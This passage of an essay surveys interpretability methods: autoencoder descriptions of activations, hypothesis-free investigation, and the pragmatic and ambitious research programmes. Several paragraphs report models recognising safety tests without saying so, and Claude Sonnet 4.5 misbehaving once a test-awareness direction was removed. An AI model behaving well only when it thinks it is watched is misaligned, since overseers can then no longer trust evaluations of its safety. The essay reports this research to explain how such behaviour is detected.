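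There is some direct evidence that reconstructions can improve while descriptions become less useful. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested verbalisers for Qwen3-8B, a small language model, throughout their training. One test measured whether the descriptions revealed the historical period of a passage from an old book, and another whether they mentioned a plausible method for a maths problem that the model had answered without showing its working. Scores on both tests rose quickly during the first 100 rounds of training, then declined over the next 400, although the reconstructions kept improving.

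Bazzani and Mossing also found that Qwen3-8B could usually judge a writer's age group, native language or period better from the descriptions than from the text. So the descriptions contained knowledge that the model had but could not report when asked. However, a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better than Qwen from the text alone. A stronger model is therefore a better way to learn about the writer, though the descriptions are useful for finding out what the weaker model had noticed.

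### Reading first and testing afterwards

The most convincing uses of these methods begin with an open-ended search and end with a targeted test. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or other languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not know why, so they read the descriptions at each point in such a conversation. Well before the model replied in Russian, the descriptions included the claim that the user's first language was really Russian. The user had mentioned vodka, but the claim appeared before that mention, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

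The researchers counted how often the descriptions from five such conversations mentioned each language, and the language the model would switch to came up far more often than any other. They also guessed that some training examples had prompts translated into English and replies left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. The investigation was hypothesis-free in the weak sense until they read the descriptions, and after that they were running ordinary tests that could have failed.

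The couplet shows another way of doing this. The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse instead of a rabbit, and a house instead of a habit. They turned both versions back into activations and added the difference between them to the model's activations. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is good evidence that the activation influences the rhyme, though the failures suggest that the description captured only part of the plan.

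Researchers can also use the method to look for a specific concept. A team at Anthropic wanted to know how often Claude suspects that it is being tested but doesn't say so. They had a language model read the descriptions and flag any that mentioned a test. Anthropic reports signs of suspicion in 16 per cent of runs of one safety test, in which the model never voiced any, and in less than 1 per cent of real conversations. The rate also tended to fall when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that only indicates that a prompt looks artificial would change in the same way. This seems right, and targeted probes have the same problem.

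The table shows which of the three senses of "hypothesis-free" each of the main studies satisfies. None satisfies the strong sense, because in each study someone chose which texts and activations to examine.

| Study | Fixed in advance | Left open | Hypothesis-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing and steering benchmarks | The concepts, with examples | Only how well each method works | No |
| DeepMind's probes for harmful intent | The concept, with labels | Only how well each method works | No |
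| Headlines and clicks | The outcome to predict | Which concepts predict it | Weak sense; nearly middle, about readers |
| Addition and rhyme | The task | How the network does it | Weak sense |
| Hidden-objective audit | That there is an objective | What it is | Weak sense |
| Plain-English descriptions | One layer and a style of description | What the network represents | Weak sense; nearly middle, about one network |

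The harmful-intent study belongs partly in another row, because it also used both approaches in a small way. While comparing their probes, the DeepMind team looked at which dictionary items the probes relied on and found that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting. For example, prompts from one source tended to end in brackets, which nobody had been looking for. The team removed these differences before running the comparison.

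### Measurable tasks or full understanding

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which ran that comparison, now advocates what it calls a pragmatic vision. It argues that a project should start from a goal that matters for making advanced AI go well, and measure progress on a concrete task that stands in for that goal. Researchers should try the simplest methods first, including asking the model or reading its written reasoning. The team says it spent much of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, but learned little from this about whether the autoencoders were useful, and much more from a few practical tasks.

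The team's favourite example is a targeted study. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 no longer misbehaved in their existing safety tests, but the model had also become good at recognising tests. When they found a direction in its activations for the concept of being tested and subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple one.

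Nanda's team allows for limited open-ended work. Researchers may follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and should then show that their findings help with some task, which they need not have chosen beforehand. The team considers the hidden-objective audit a good task for such work because it measures understanding directly.

Some researchers object that asking for useful results within ten years would discourage the most important discoveries, which they think come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Nanda's team accepts that the objection might be right and thinks that some of the field should follow its curiosity. But it suspects that too many people already do, because they enjoy it.

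Newton and Darwin worked without knowing what their results would be good for, but that is different from working without a target. Newton had the definite target of explaining the motions of the planets. An auditor who reads thousands of descriptions to find out whether a model is safe to release has a practical purpose but no particular concept in mind. So the case for curiosity supports letting researchers choose their own problems, but it supports unsupervised search less than it may seem to.

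*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. It compares less demanding methods to debugging a program by making it print messages, each of which gives a small and possibly misleading clue. Full understanding would be like using a debugger, which shows at once how many of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. It also argues that people can rely on a safety method for longer if they know why it works, because they will have some idea of when it will stop working.

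This programme has its own measurable tasks. A circuit is a small part of a network that is supposed to produce some behaviour, and researchers can test a proposed circuit by disabling the rest of the network and checking whether the behaviour survives. In 2022 researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words, to explain one simple behaviour. Each head has 64 channels, for a total of more than 1,500 channels. The author's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and says that its methods impose few preconceptions on what it will find. But to get these explanations, the team trains new networks that are easier to understand, and it begins by choosing a behaviour to explain.

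One critic replied that full understanding is impossible, because a capable network contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. The critic added that no one can answer even a single question about the network with certainty, since some unexamined structure might always change the answer. If the aim is only to answer questions more reliably than simpler methods can, the critic saw little reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic. The critic still wanted most of it to continue, partly because it seems more likely to apply to future AI systems that are very different from today's.
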